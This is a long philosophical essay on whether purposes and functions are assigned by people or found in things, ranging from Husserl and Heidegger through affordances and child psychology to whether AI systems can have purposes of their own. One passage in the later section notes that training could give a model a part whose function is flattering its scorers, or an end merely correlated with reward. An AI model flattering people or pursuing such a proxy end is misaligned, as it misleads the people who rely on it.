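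Staiti (2023) defends Husserl's reasoning in *Presentations and evaluations*. On this reading, only what Husserl called *objectifying* acts, such as perceptions, relate to an object independently, because they posit something as being there. Delight relates to an object only through one of these acts.

This theory is about dependence, not timing. A tune depends on its notes, but nobody hears the notes first and the tune a moment later. Husserl can likewise say that the woman sees a lovely river straight away, even though its loveliness for her depends on her seeing it.

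Husserl says something close to this in the second volume of his *Ideas*, which he worked on from 1912 to 1928 but never published. *Varieties of Presence* (Heinämaa, 2011) quotes passages in which he writes that ordinary life has nothing to do with the objects of natural science. People use the word "things" for gardens, tables, clothes and tools, he writes, and these are all "value-objects" or "use-objects". A value-free thing is an abstraction, which a scientist reaches by leaving out most of what she normally notices. Even while she examines a crystal as mere matter, she depends on a microscope that she treats as an instrument and on colleagues she treats as people.

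So Husserl didn't think that people meet a bare object first. But he also wrote that "there is nothing that does not affect the emotions", which is hard to reconcile with one-sided dependence. If people never perceive anything without some feeling about it, perceiving seems to depend on feeling too. Lo thinks that parts of the second volume are incompatible with the earlier theory. Husserl could reply that any particular feeling might fall away. The woman could stop loving the Wharfe and still see it, but she couldn't love it without being aware of it in some way. This keeps the dependence one-sided, but no longer requires anyone to have had a wholly neutral perception.

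### The hammer in use

Martin Heidegger, who had been Husserl's assistant, attacked the two-step picture in *Being and Time* (1927). He took Husserl to be saying that things are simply there in front of us, with values attached to them afterwards. Heinämaa points out that Heidegger based his criticism on Husserl's earlier, published works, although Husserl had sent him the manuscript of the second volume in 1925. The criticism therefore applies better to the two-step picture than to Husserl's own view.

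Heidegger thought that people mostly encounter things by using them. He called tools and other useful things *equipment*, and their way of being *readiness-to-hand*. An object that someone merely looks at or measures is *present-at-hand*. Heidegger writes in *Being and Time* that the less we "just stare at the hammer-Thing" and the more we take hold of it and use it, the better we encounter it as what it is. Using it involves its own kind of sight, which guides the carpenter's hand.

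According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger* (2011), a skilled carpenter whose work is going well isn't conscious of the hammer, the nails or the bench as separate objects. She notices the hammer if its head comes loose, she can't find it or it is in her way. Even then she encounters a broken or missing hammer rather than a lump of iron with a certain mass, just as a driver with a puncture encounters a damaged tyre and not simply a quantity of rubber.

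Heidegger also denied that a tool could be what it is by itself. A hammer is for hammering, hammering is for fastening boards, and the boards keep out the weather for the sake of the people who will live behind them. The hammer makes sense only as part of this arrangement. The same seems true of a screwdriver, which would make little sense to someone who had never seen a screw.

The Stanford entry reports the worry that the perfectly smooth skill in this description is an ideal, because a carpenter seldom loses all awareness of her movements and of the thing in her hand. But this doesn't bring back the two-step picture, because when she notices the thing in her hand, she still perceives it as a hammer rather than as a bare object.

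### The river as water-power

Heidegger extended the account to nature. In *Being and Time*, he wrote that for people at work the wood is a forest of timber, the mountain is a quarry and "the river is water-power" (extracted in Hyperlogos' online collection *presence-at-hand*). He contrasted the spring people know in a valley with the "source" a geographer fixes on a map, and the flowers of the hedgerow with the botanist's plants.

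This is plausible for a miller, but much less so for someone walking by the Wharfe on a Sunday. Heidegger partly allows for the walker, because in the same passage he mentions a nature that "enthralls us as landscape" and remains hidden from anyone who treats it as merely present-at-hand. He doesn't explain there how landscape fits into his division between using things and inspecting them.

In *Ontologia instrumentalista*, the Heidegger scholar Michael Zimmerman argues that *Being and Time* treats using things as the basic way of encountering them, with detached looking as the only alternative. He compares the book's remark about water-power with Heidegger's later complaint that modern technology shows us the earth as a coal-mining district. Zimmerman also reports Hubert Dreyfus's reply that, despite the initial resemblance between the two remarks, Heidegger had a craftsman's workshop in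 mind in the earlier book, not an industrial stockpile.

Husserl's list of what people encounter is longer than Heidegger's. As Heinämaa describes it, the list includes other people, works of art, religious and legal institutions, and wild nature outside all human projects, none of which is a mere thing or a piece of equipment. His list fits the Whanganui better than Heidegger's division does. People who regard that river as a living whole with a claim on them don't meet it as bare water, and they would object to being told that they meet it as something to use.

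### Adding a value to a thing

Besides his description, Heidegger gave an argument in §21 of *Being and Time*. His main opponent there is Descartes, who held that the basic feature of physical things is extension in space. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that a hammer is at bottom a mere thing, with a size and a weight, and that its usefulness is a value added to it.
2. The added value is then one more definite characteristic of the thing, alongside its size and weight.
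3. Adding characteristics to a mere thing only gives us a mere thing with more characteristics.
4. But being equipment isn't a matter of having more characteristics. It consists in having a place among other equipment and in what people do.
5. So adding values to mere things can't explain what equipment is.

The Stanford entry calls this argument "(at best) incomplete". It grants that a useful thing has definite features but asks why having them should make it a mere thing. A computer on a writer's desk has the feature of being what he is writing with, but only in that setting. If a characteristic can depend on a whole arrangement of tools and purposes, the third step fails. Listing all of a hammer's characteristics of this kind might be very hard, but that doesn't make it impossible.

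Dreyfus replies on Heidegger's behalf that listing a hammer's characteristics gives us knowledge *that* various things are true of it, whereas the carpenter knows *how* to use it. If nobody can reduce knowing how to knowing that, no list will capture her grasp of the hammer. This is a good point about the carpenter, but the argument was supposed to be about the hammer. Similarly, it is a fact that a sonata is in B flat, even though a pianist's ability to play it isn't a collection of facts.

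The argument is most effective against the idea that usefulness is a coating on objects, as Hume's talk of "gilding" them with feeling can suggest. It has less force against the view that a function is a relation between an object and those who make or use it. Heidegger himself describes the hammer through its relations to nails, boards, shelter and people. He concedes in §18 that one could treat these formally as a system of relations, and warns only that this may lose much of what the experience is like. An account that leaves out the experience can still be right about the relations.

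### Gibson's affordances

Psychologists reached a similar position by studying perception. In 1935 Kurt Koffka, a founder of Gestalt psychology, remarked that a fruit says "Eat me" and water says "Drink me". He meant that people seem to see the invitation directly rather than infer it from colour and shape. Gestalt psychologists called this felt pull towards action *demand character*, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces James Gibson's idea of *affordances* to it.

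For Koffka, an object's pull depended on what someone needed at the time, so a postbox attracted a person only if she had a letter to post. Gibson dropped this condition in 1979, when he defined an affordance as what the environment offers an animal, for good or ill, whether or not the animal currently wants it. An apple affords eating even to someone who has just had lunch, and a cliff affords falling off.

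Gibson thought that animals perceive surfaces, openings, obstacles and other features of a habitat, and can discover what these mean. He argues in *The Meaningful Environment* that if people perceived only what physics describes, they would have to impose meanings on it. *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026), a blog post that rereads Gibson's account, says he treats an environment as an arrangement of surfaces that offer possibilities for action. It adds that psychologists still argue about what affordances are.

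Gibson said that an affordance is neither an objective property nor a subjective one, or that it is both. Stairs illustrate this. In 1984 the psychologist William Warren asked short and tall men which steps they could climb without using their hands or knees. The tall men accepted higher steps, but the limit for both groups was about 0.88 times the man's leg length, close to what a mechanical model of the body predicted. Whether a person can climb a step depends on its height relative to their leg, not on its height alone or on anyone's opinion.

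Whether a step is climbable depends on who is climbing, but not on what they think about it. Some of Gibson's followers, such as Michael Turvey, regard affordances as dispositions of the environment that are realized when a suitable animal is present. Anthony Chemero regards them as relations between features of the environment and the abilities of animals. On either view, a pool in the Wharfe could afford swimming even if nobody had ever entered the valley, so it is a clear case of usefulness that nobody has to assign.

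But an affordance isn't the same as a function. A coin affords turning a screw and the Wharfe affords drowning, but those aren't their functions. An old screwdriver with a snapped tip no longer affords driving screws, though that is still its function. Gibson's theory also has trouble explaining status. He wrote that a postbox affords posting letters to people in a community with a postal system. But a letter would drop just as easily into a litter bin with a same-sized slot. The difference lies in what postal workers do and the rules they accept, not in how either object fits a human hand.

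### First in experience and first in existence

The main reply to Heidegger is that what people experience first need not exist first. A child learns that a banknote is money years before she learns what it is made of, but somebody had to make the paper before it could be money. Similarly, the bed of the Wharfe existed before anyone swam, fished or built a mill there, regardless of what the miller noticed first.

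Searle can therefore accept nearly everything in Heidegger's description. He says that people find it harder to see cars and bathtubs as mere physical objects than as cars and bathtubs. Children grow up among such things and take their functions for granted, and people have to think abstractly to see a full bath as a hollow piece of enamelled iron with water in it. For Searle, this shows only that people have become used to functions that depend on them.

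Heidegger anticipated part of this reply. He grants, for the sake of argument, that there can be something ready-to-hand only because there is something present-at-hand. He then asks whether it follows that readiness-to-hand is founded on presence-at-hand, and clearly expects the answer to be no. He also insists that readiness-to-hand is how things are "in themselves", not a "subjective colouring" that people give to a neutral world-stuff.

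Heidegger used the "being" of a thing to mean whatever makes it intelligible as the thing it is. Later in the book he says that entities exist independently of anyone's experience of them, but that being depends on someone understanding it. So in these remarks he is claiming that nobody could understand what a hammer is by starting with a lump of iron and adding facts about it one at a time, not that tools would be tools without us. Searle claims that there would be iron but no hammers if there had never been any makers or users. The two claims are compatible, and both seem true.

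Husserl had put the dependence the other way round, in a way Heidegger might have accepted. In *Common Sense*, Barry Smith (1995), who later debated Searle, explains that for Husserl the everyday world is above all a world of objects that people use. Yet that world isn't there for any particular purpose, because, in Husserl's phrase, "every end presupposes it". Someone can build a mill to grind corn only if there is already a river, and a bank to build on, that she didn't put there for the mill.

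The word "assign" still misleads in one way, even about what exists, because it suggests that an object always exists before it has a function. This is true of a stone that a woman picks up to use as a paperweight. But a toolmaker shapes steel so that it will drive screws, so the finished screwdriver never existed without a function. Rivers, like the stone, exist before people give them functions, and apples are somewhere in between.

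### Pointed rocks

Philosophers describe experience mostly from their own case. Psychologists have asked other people, including children, which things they take to be for something.

The best-known work is Deborah Kelemen's. In *Why Are Rocks Pointy?* (1999), she asked American first-, second- and fourth-graders, and adults, to choose between explanations of unfamiliar animals and natural objects. For example, they were asked why some rocks were pointed. One explanation was physical, that bits of material had piled up over a long time. Two others gave a purpose, either that the points kept animals from sitting on the rocks and smashing them or that animals could scratch themselves on them. Adults mostly kept purposes for living things, while the children also chose them for rocks. In a second study, Kelemen first told participants how physical processes form such objects, and only the fourth-graders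 became less inclined to choose purposes.

Kelemen calls this tendency "promiscuous teleology". Teleology is the philosophical term for explanation by purpose. The tendency also appears outside the West and in non-religious societies. Adena Schachner, Liqi Zhu and colleagues (2017) gave similar questions to children and adults in mainland China. The adults accepted such explanations only where they were scientifically warranted. The children accepted them more widely, but less so with each higher grade.

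But a child who picks a purpose from a list may not have thought of it herself. Ivelisse Sánchez Tapia, Susan Gelman and colleagues (2016) asked Quechua-speaking preschoolers in Peru and English-speaking preschoolers in the United States open questions, such as why a mountain is tall. The children seldom gave purposes for lifeless natural things. In an earlier study, Marissa Greif and colleagues showed preschoolers pictures of unfamiliar animals and tools and let them ask whatever they liked. The children often asked what a tool was for, but they asked other things about the animals, such as what they ate and where they lived. So young children readily accept purposes for rocks when an adult offers them, but there is less evidence that they look for such purposes themselves.

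It is also unclear what the children mean. In 2013, bethany ojalehto, Sandra Waxman and Douglas Medin argued that such answers may express an appreciation of how living things relate to one another and to their surroundings, rather than a belief that someone designed nature. They raised two puzzles for Kelemen's interpretation. Infants can already tell natural things from made ones, so it would be odd for schoolchildren to confuse them. And if people need Western science to overcome a mistaken belief in purposes, it is hard to see how Indigenous people without that schooling could be such expert ecologists.

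On this interpretation, "The rocks are pointed so that animals can scratch" might mean little more than that pointed rocks are good for an itchy animal. That would be a claim about an affordance, and it could be true. A forced choice between explanations that cite piled-up material and scratching animals can't show whether a child sees the rock as made for scratching or merely handy for it.

### Scientists in a hurry

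Adults may keep the tendency and learn to suppress it. Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston (2013) tested physical scientists from leading American universities, undergraduates, and other adults close to the scientists' age. Participants judged whether one-sentence explanations, such as "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe", were true or false. Some had about three seconds per sentence, and others had no time limit.

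The scientists accepted fewer mistaken purposes overall than the other groups, but like them, they accepted more when they had to hurry. The hurried scientists still did well on control sentences unrelated to purposes, so they were not simply guessing. In a second study, scientists did no better than scholars in the humanities, which suggests that long education in general reduces the tendency and that training in physics adds little.

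The objection about relations applies here too. Animals do depend on oxygen from plants, and someone with three seconds to decide might approve of the sentence for that reason without noticing the words "so that". Elisa Järnefelt, Caitlin Canfield and Kelemen (2015) showed non-religious adults in the United States and Finland pictures of natural scenes and objects and asked directly whether some being had purposefully made each thing. People who had to answer quickly said yes more often than those who could take their time. Those answers are harder to interpret as remarks about ecology, so at least some hasty judgements do seem to involve design. But the experiment can't show whether the hasty answers or the slower ones are closer to what people really believe.

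These studies could not show whether rocks have purposes. The psychologists counted an answer as mistaken because they already knew that geologists explain the shape of rocks without mentioning animals that need to scratch. But the studies can weaken one argument for purposes in nature, which is that they seem obvious. If children would find it natural to say that rocks are for scratching whether or not it was true, then the fact that it seems natural is no evidence that it is true. The same applies to anyone's certainty that rivers exist to water the fields.

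Evidence that hurried people over-apply the word "for" doesn't help Searle much in his dispute about hearts. His opponents base their claim that the heart is for pumping on natural selection, or on the heart's role in keeping the body alive, rather than on intuition, so this evidence can't refute their theories.

### Protests against a puppet

Children's judgements matter more directly when an object's function depends partly on people accepting it. Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) taught two- and three-year-olds simple games with new objects. A puppet then asked to join in and made a mistake in the game. For comparison, the puppet did the same thing in a setting where it wasn't a mistake. Children of both ages objected or tried to correct the puppet more often when it was breaking a rule, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly.

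Emily Wyman, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2009) tested something closer to Searle's formula that X counts as Y in context C. Their three-year-olds played two pretend games in which the same object stood for different things. The children protested when a puppet joined one game but used the object as if it were playing the other. They didn't protest when the puppet did the same thing in the right game. In another study, children accepted that a puppet who hadn't joined the game could use the object in the ordinary way.

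Since the object and the movement were the same in both conditions, the children can't have been reacting to the physical act alone. They seem to have understood that an object had a certain role in one game and not in another. They didn't need to know how the object got that role, and it is very unlikely that they were applying a theory of status.

The pattern appears in several cultures. Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues (2022) taught a sorting game to 376 children aged five to eight from eight societies, some small and rural. Each child then watched another who seemed to be breaking the rules. In every society, children intervened more often than they did when the other child was following the rules, though how often they intervened, and whether they used words or gestures, varied a good deal.

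The pointed rocks would be the same without children's beliefs about them. In a game, though, a block is a playing piece partly because the players accept the rules, so a psychologist who observes that acceptance has found part of what the block's function depends on. This doesn't prove Searle right about other functions, because someone who believes in natural functions can agree about playing pieces and still think that apples were for spreading seeds before there were any children. The protests also don't refute the Whanganui view that people's acceptance can be a response to what a river already is, because nobody holds that view about a block in a new game.

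### The box of tacks

People can find it hard to set aside an object's familiar use, which should be easy if they see a bare object first and then choose a use for it. Karl Duncker tested this in Germany, in work that appeared in English in 1945. He asked people to fix candles to a door at eye level. They had small cardboard boxes, tacks and other objects, and the solution was to tack the boxes to the door as shelves. All seven people given empty boxes solved the problem, but only three of the seven given boxes holding candles, tacks and matches did. Duncker called the difficulty *functional fixedness*.

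Groups of seven are very small, but Robert Adamson repeated the experiment in 1952 with 57 students and got a similar result. Of the 28 who received empty boxes, 24 succeeded, compared with 12 of the 29 who received full ones.

Fixedness does not seem to depend on living among can openers and other gadgets that each do one job. Tim German and Clark Barrett (2005) tested adolescents among the Shuar of the Ecuadorian Amazon, who had few such objects. These adolescents were also slower to find an unusual use for an object when the experimenters had first shown them its usual one.

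Very young children seem not to be held back by an object's usual use. German and Margaret Defeyter (2000) gave children a problem in which a toy had to reach a high shelf and a box could serve as a step. Children of six and seven took longer to think of this if the box had come to them full of things, but five-year-olds did not. The five-year-olds may have had a looser idea of what a box is for, which included almost anything somebody wanted to do with it. They still weren't seeing a bare object, since a step is a use too.

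These results support Heidegger's description of adults, who see a container and have trouble seeing anything else. They also show that this description of the object is incomplete, because the full boxes were strong enough to hold a candle the entire time, even though 17 students in Adamson's experiment never noticed.

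## Whether an artificial system can have purposes of its own

When one of Adamson's students tacked a box to the door, she gave the box a new function, and that function clearly came from her. Suppose a gardener goes away for the weekend and tells a robot to keep his greenhouse below 25 °C. The robot runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict how a text will continue. Its camera shows the greenhouse door blowing shut, so it fetches a stone from the path and props the door open. The stone now seems to be a doorstop. The gardener has never thought about the stone, so either the robot made it a doorstop or he did so without knowing.

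### Three meanings of "assign"

Someone who says that the robot assigned the stone a purpose may mean only that the robot treats the stone as something for holding the door. The robot picks a stone that is heavy enough, puts it back when it slips, and looks for a brick if the stone is too light. A landslip could also leave a stone against the door, but it would do none of these things.

The gardener told the robot to keep the greenhouse cool and left it to work out how. The stronger claim that the robot uses the stone for a purpose nobody gave it is therefore false in this case.

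Assigning can also mean giving the stone a status that binds other people, as when a council declares a stone to be a boundary mark. A neighbour has no duty to leave this stone alone merely because the robot put it there.

A person, too, can assign a function to an object without the purpose being their own and without others having to respect the choice. If the gardener had left his nephew in charge, we would say that the nephew made the stone a doorstop, although the purpose was his uncle's and nobody else had to respect the nephew's choice.

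### The argument that machines only carry out purposes

Philosophers who doubt that machines can assign purposes usually rely on a distinction between *original* purposes, which an agent has in its own right, and *derived* purposes, which a thing has only because its maker or user has them.

1. Only something with original purposes can assign a function to a thing.
2. A computer's states have a meaning or purpose only because of the people who make and use it.
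3. So a computer has no original purposes.
4. So a computer never assigns functions and only carries out those that people assign.

The reason for the first premise is that if every purpose came from some other purpose, none could arise. But this reasoning requires an original purpose only at the start of the chain. A company's buyer can sign contracts only because the company gave her the authority, yet her signature still binds the company. The robot might likewise make a stone a doorstop on the gardener's behalf.

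The sceptic can answer that the robot doesn't know what a doorstop is, while the buyer does know what a contract is. Searle requires someone to be capable of understanding what the thing is for, so the gardener's order would have to cover whatever the robot picks up, much as people's acceptance of money covers banknotes they have never seen. That is possible, but it is less plausible if the robot props the door open with the gardener's violin, because he would deny that he had made it a doorstop.

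### The wall that runs a word processor

The second premise matters more. Searle had defended it since 1980 with a story about a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room, answering Chinese questions by following a rulebook for manipulating the symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

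That argument assumed that a computer manipulates symbols. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a later presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, Searle denied that even this is a fact about the machine alone. Computer scientists define computers by their 0s and 1s, but nothing in physics is a 0 or a 1. The philosopher Ned Block had pointed out that a circuit may represent the two digits by 4 volts and 7 volts, but only by convention, and that a suitable arrangement of cats, mice and cheese could do the same job. Engineers, by contrast, define a carburettor by its physical effect, so it can be made only from materials that can produce that effect, such as brass or steel.

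Searle argues that everything computes if computing requires only that someone could assign 0s and 1s to a thing's states. The molecules in the wall behind him move in so many ways that some pattern in their movements matches the structure of the word processor WordStar. By the usual definition, the wall is therefore running WordStar, and if it is big enough, it is running every other program too.

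Hilary Putnam had argued in a similar way about *finite-state automata*, which are machines with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. A turnstile, for example, stays locked until somebody inserts a coin, and then stays unlocked until somebody pushes through. If we note a rock's exact condition at each second after noon, and call the first condition "locked", the next "unlocked", and so on, the rock has apparently done just what a busy turnstile does.

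In *On implementing a computation* (1994), Chalmers replies that a physical system runs a computation only if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), he applies this to Putnam's argument. *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* sets out the conditions he adds. The changes from state to state must be reliable and hold even for situations that never arose. The system must also mirror every change the automaton could make, not only those in a single run. For example, an unlocked turnstile would have stayed unlocked if nobody had pushed it, but nothing in the rock corresponds to that, because we labelled only what actually happened. Similarly, WordStar would have shown a "b" if the typist had pressed a different key, but nothing in the wall corresponds to the keys that nobody pressed.

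Copeland (1996), in *What is computation?*, excludes the wall differently. He thinks a device computes if it is a suitable model of an algorithm and its supporting machinery, and he distinguishes standard models from nonstandard ones. Scheutz (1998) explains that the argument about the wall depends on nonstandard readings of the words for a computer's parts. A word like "memory" might have to refer to a different scatter of molecules at every moment. Even so, Scheutz finds a contrived reading on which walls pass Copeland's test, so the definition may need further work.

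In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends the weaker claim that, for a limited time, any open physical system matches the trace of an automaton running one program on one input. He uses it against the view that feelings consist in running a program. It has some force there, since it would be strange if whether something hurts now depended on events that never happened. But purposes do seem to depend on what would have happened. Saying that the robot fetched the stone to hold the door partly means that it would have tried something else if there had been no stone.

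### What is left of Searle's claim

Searle concedes that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. But he thinks the deeper problem is that a physical state counts as a computational state only relative to a role somebody assigns to it.

White, in *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*, answers that depending on a description isn't the same as depending on an observer. Cells process DNA in groups of three bases, most of which stand for a particular amino acid. Which group stands for which amino acid is partly an accident, and a biologist has to use these concepts to describe what the cell does. But cells were processing DNA this way long before there were biologists. White also quotes the philosopher Endicott, who complains that Searle uses "intrinsic" in three ways: for what physics determines, for what we can define in physical terms, and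 for what is real. A feature could fail one of the first two tests and still be real.

These replies seem right about the wall, and probably about computers too. A laptop has the causal structure of one program and not another, whether or not anyone is looking at it. But computation might still depend partly on people. Gualtiero Piccinini defines a computing mechanism as one whose *function* is to process its states according to a rule that ignores what the states are made of. Someone who thinks that people assign every function could accept this definition and still agree with Searle.

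Even if there is a fact about which program a machine is running, we couldn't infer from it what the machine's states are about, let alone what its purposes are. The same program can add up sheep or millimetres of rain. Chalmers's reply therefore rebuts one argument for the sceptic's second premise, but it doesn't answer the Chinese room argument.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) argues against the Chinese room. A finite rulebook can't list the answer to every sum that a Chinese speaker might set, so it must contain a general method. Choi says that a system *knows* a subject if the number of independent answers it can give keeps growing while the length of its description stays the same. Rivers score poorly on this measure because water runs down a 31-degree slope in much the same way as down a 30-degree one. Choi concludes that, where we can specify which answers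 are correct, meaning consists entirely of putting the right procedures in the right order.

That claim is reasonable for arithmetic, but it helps less with purposes. A greenhouse has no correct temperature until somebody wants to grow something in it. Choi's measure applies only once there is a standard of correctness, and Choi leaves the origin of intentionality to a separate work.

### A coin detector in Panama

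Daniel Dennett rejects the contrast between original and derived purposes. One of his examples from the 1980s is the device that accepts quarters in an American drinks machine. If the device accepts a worthless metal disc, we say it has made a mistake, but only because its makers and owners want it to detect quarters.

Suppose that somebody ships the device to Panama. American mints struck the quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984 from the same stock as American quarters, so vending machines couldn't distinguish them. The device accepts the Panamanian coins as readily as it accepted the American ones. Once it is at work there, its purpose has changed and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, although nothing inside the device is different.

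The device's response to the first Panamanian coin is harder to interpret. Dennett agrees with Millikan that the interpretation depends on how the device got there. If the owner of the local soft-drink franchise chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, it did its new job correctly on the first day. If it reached Panama by accident, the first acceptance didn't mean anything, although people might soon find a use for the device.

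Nearly everyone, including Searle, can accept this about a coin detector. Dennett holds that it is also true of people. In his view, if a person's history, surroundings and behaviour don't settle what she means or wants, no further fact inside her does.

### A robot that guards a sleeper

In Dennett's other example, a person wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can do so only by lying unconscious in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. She can't rely on her descendants to look after the capsule, so she builds a robot around it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, and compete or cooperate with other people's robots for scarce supplies. She can't give it instructions while she is unconscious, so it has to form its own plans, some of which may take a century. Another robot may persuade it to abandon her.

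According to the sceptic, the robot still has only derived purposes. Dennett turns this against the sceptic:

1. The robot's purposes are derived, because somebody designed it to protect her.
2. Human beings also come from a process of design, since natural selection made us, in Richard Dawkins's phrase, "survival machines" for our genes.
3. So if the robot's purposes are derived for that reason, ours are too.

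Dennett infers that purposes are normally derived, and that the robot's purposes differ from ours only in degree.

The natural reply is that genes have no purposes to pass on. The sleeper wanted to survive and designed the robot accordingly, whereas natural selection never wanted anything. Dennett accepts this and asks how our real purposes could depend on something that has purposes only figuratively. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, he credits Darwin with uniting the world of physics with the world of meaning and purpose by explaining how good design can arise without a designer who understands it. But if purposes first arose from a process that had none, then we really do differ from the robot, because nobody gave us our purposes.

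It is doubtful how much this difference matters. A couple might have a daughter so that somebody will run the farm, but she might want to be a cellist instead. Her wish to play the cello would still be her own. So the fact that someone made a thing for a purpose doesn't show that all its purposes are derived. The same point counts against the first step of Dennett's argument. A sceptic who accepts this point can drop the claim about origins and look for something that the daughter has now and the robot lacks.

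Dennett's position is also counterintuitive, since most people think they know what they want and find it hard to believe that their wants could depend on how an interpreter makes sense of them. He is probably right about some cases, though. A walker who asks for water may never have considered whether lemonade would do, and there may be no fact about whether she wanted water or just a cold drink. But that doesn't mean her thirst, or her purpose in asking, belonged to somebody else.

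### Functions that training produces

An engineer designed every part of the coin detector, but nobody designed most of the inner workings of a language model. The model consists mainly of billions of numbers called *weights*. Developers have it predict the next piece of a text, adjust the weights slightly to reduce its error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. They then usually apply *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces whole answers or series of actions, a person or another program scores them, and the developers adjust the weights again to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

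Suppose that one part of a trained model tracks whether a quotation is still open. The part arose in training, without an engineer designing it, because tracking quotations reduced the model's errors. Each version of the model is a slightly altered copy of the one before, so on Millikan's theory tracking quotations would be that part's proper function. Justin Garson's theory is harder to apply. He allows that a part can acquire a function without being copied if it outlasts its rivals, as some connections between nerve cells do. But he requires the competition to occur within a population, and it isn't clear that the weights of a single model compete.

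Training can produce functions that developers didn't want. If the people who score answers prefer flattering ones, training may produce a part of the model whose function is to flatter them. The scorers would have selected for that function without assigning it, just as farmers who weed their fields select for weeds that look like wheat. On Millikan's theory, the sceptic's second premise is therefore false, because a computer can have states whose functions don't come from anyone's intentions.

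Fred Dretske thought that an engineer's plans give a machine only assigned functions, but that a machine can acquire functions of its own by learning from its surroundings. He told Dennett that people could in principle build an artefact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it when it was created. Jerry Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between a learning period, in which a state is still getting its meaning, and a later period in which it can be mistaken. He questioned whether anything marks the end of the learning period. Many language models do have a fairly clear end to learning, since developers stop adjusting the weights before they release the model. Dennett's objection is harder to answer. If a lifetime of learning can give a state its function, he saw no reason why natural selection couldn't do the same for states that an animal has from birth.

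But something can have a function without having a purpose of its own, as a heart does, since it doesn't want anything. Patrick Butlin's work on machine learning helps to explain what more might be needed. A system that learns only from separate predictions improves each output separately. In reinforcement learning, what the system does now affects what it faces next, and its score can depend on the whole episode, so training favours some outputs for the sake of what they lead to. Butlin concludes that systems trained in this way are agents, while those that learn only to improve individual outputs are not.

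If the greenhouse robot learned in this way to prop doors open because doing so cooled the greenhouse and raised its score, it has something much like an end. Its developers chose what to score, so in one sense they gave it that end. But training might also leave a system pursuing something that merely tended to accompany a high score, such as open doors in any weather. Nobody would have given it that end, although the end would result entirely from people's choices.

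### Whether purposes require something to lose

On the organisational view of function, living things have norms of their own because they must do certain things to stay alive. Philosophers developed this view for organisms, but others can easily extend it into a requirement that anything with purposes of its own must maintain itself, which most computers would fail. A language model does nothing to keep itself running, since engineers supply the electricity and replace the broken chips. Subscriptions to a popular model may pay for its electricity, but sales from a drinks machine also pay for the electricity the machine uses.

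The robot that guards the sleeper is a stronger candidate for having purposes of its own, since it must find energy to keep working. But unlike a cell, it doesn't make its own parts. If its designer had also given it a workshop where it could rebuild itself, a defender of the organisational view would have little reason to deny that it had norms of its own, even though someone built it to guard the sleeper.

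It isn't obvious why purposes should require any of this. A hunger striker, for example, pursues an end that may kill her. Defenders of the requirement can reply that she can care about a cause only because she is alive and events can go well or badly for her. That may explain why anything matters to her, but not why a system with nothing to lose couldn't treat a stone as a doorstop. Choosing a heavy enough stone takes the same steps whether or not the chooser is in danger.

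### Desire without consciousness

Searle holds that even an unconscious belief or intention must be the kind of state that could become conscious. On this view, if the robot can't be conscious, it has no intentions and doesn't really treat the stone as anything. *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) does allow that a machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and denies only that a program is enough by itself.

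Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *AI Wellbeing* that most philosophical theories of desire don't mention consciousness. On one common theory, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Dennett and Donald Davidson hold instead that a thing has desires if its behaviour makes sense as an attempt to satisfy them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply these theories to characters in Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues created in 2023. Each character combines a language model with a written record of its observations, goals and plans. One had the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party. On either theory, it wanted to give the party, because it met every resident, invited them all, asked what activities they would like, and included their suggestions in its plans.

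Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge exceptions. According to the hedonic theory, wanting something to be true involves being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true, so a system without feelings would want nothing. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that fully believing something includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, so a system without those dispositions could at most be a borderline case of a believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we can imagine someone who acts from duty and takes no pleasure in it. They add that if aliens visited us, we could plausibly know that the aliens had desires while we were still unsure whether they were conscious. This second example is less convincing, since we might attribute desires to the aliens partly because we assumed they were conscious.

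The character in Smallville treated its conversations as a means to giving a party, but even if it wanted the party, the researchers had written that goal into its initial description. People also get many of their ends from parents and advertisers, but a new suggestion has to compete with what a person already wants, and she may reject it. An artificial system's ends would be more its own if it could weigh them against one another and sometimes give one up, instead of adopting whatever the latest description contained.

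Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term *agentic tool* for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy while people's design and use still determine its objectives. The term fits both the party planner and the greenhouse robot. The paper also warns that fluent language makes people perceive a mind behind it, much as they see faces in clouds, even when the words are insufficient evidence of one. If the robot produced the sentence "I need something to hold this door", that would be weak evidence that it had a purpose. Going to look for a brick when the stone slipped would be better evidence.

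### Sampling and choosing

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that language models have purposes in any sense that could make them responsible for what they do. At each step, a model calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, and the program then usually picks one partly at random. Keshet argues that this is not a choice, because the model doesn't endorse the result or recognise it as its own. The paper compares the model to a thermometer that shows 22 °C in a freezing room. The thermometer is faulty but not mistaken, because its reading means something only to the people who use it.

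Keshet is right that a random draw isn't a choice. But developers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable piece of text, and whether the model had purposes would still be an open question. A description of the model's probabilities doesn't rule out purposes, just as a complete description of the gardener's nerve cells wouldn't rule out his wish for tomatoes, though it wouldn't mention it. Since Keshet allows that physical processes may give rise to original intentionality in people, he needs to explain why the processes in a model can't.

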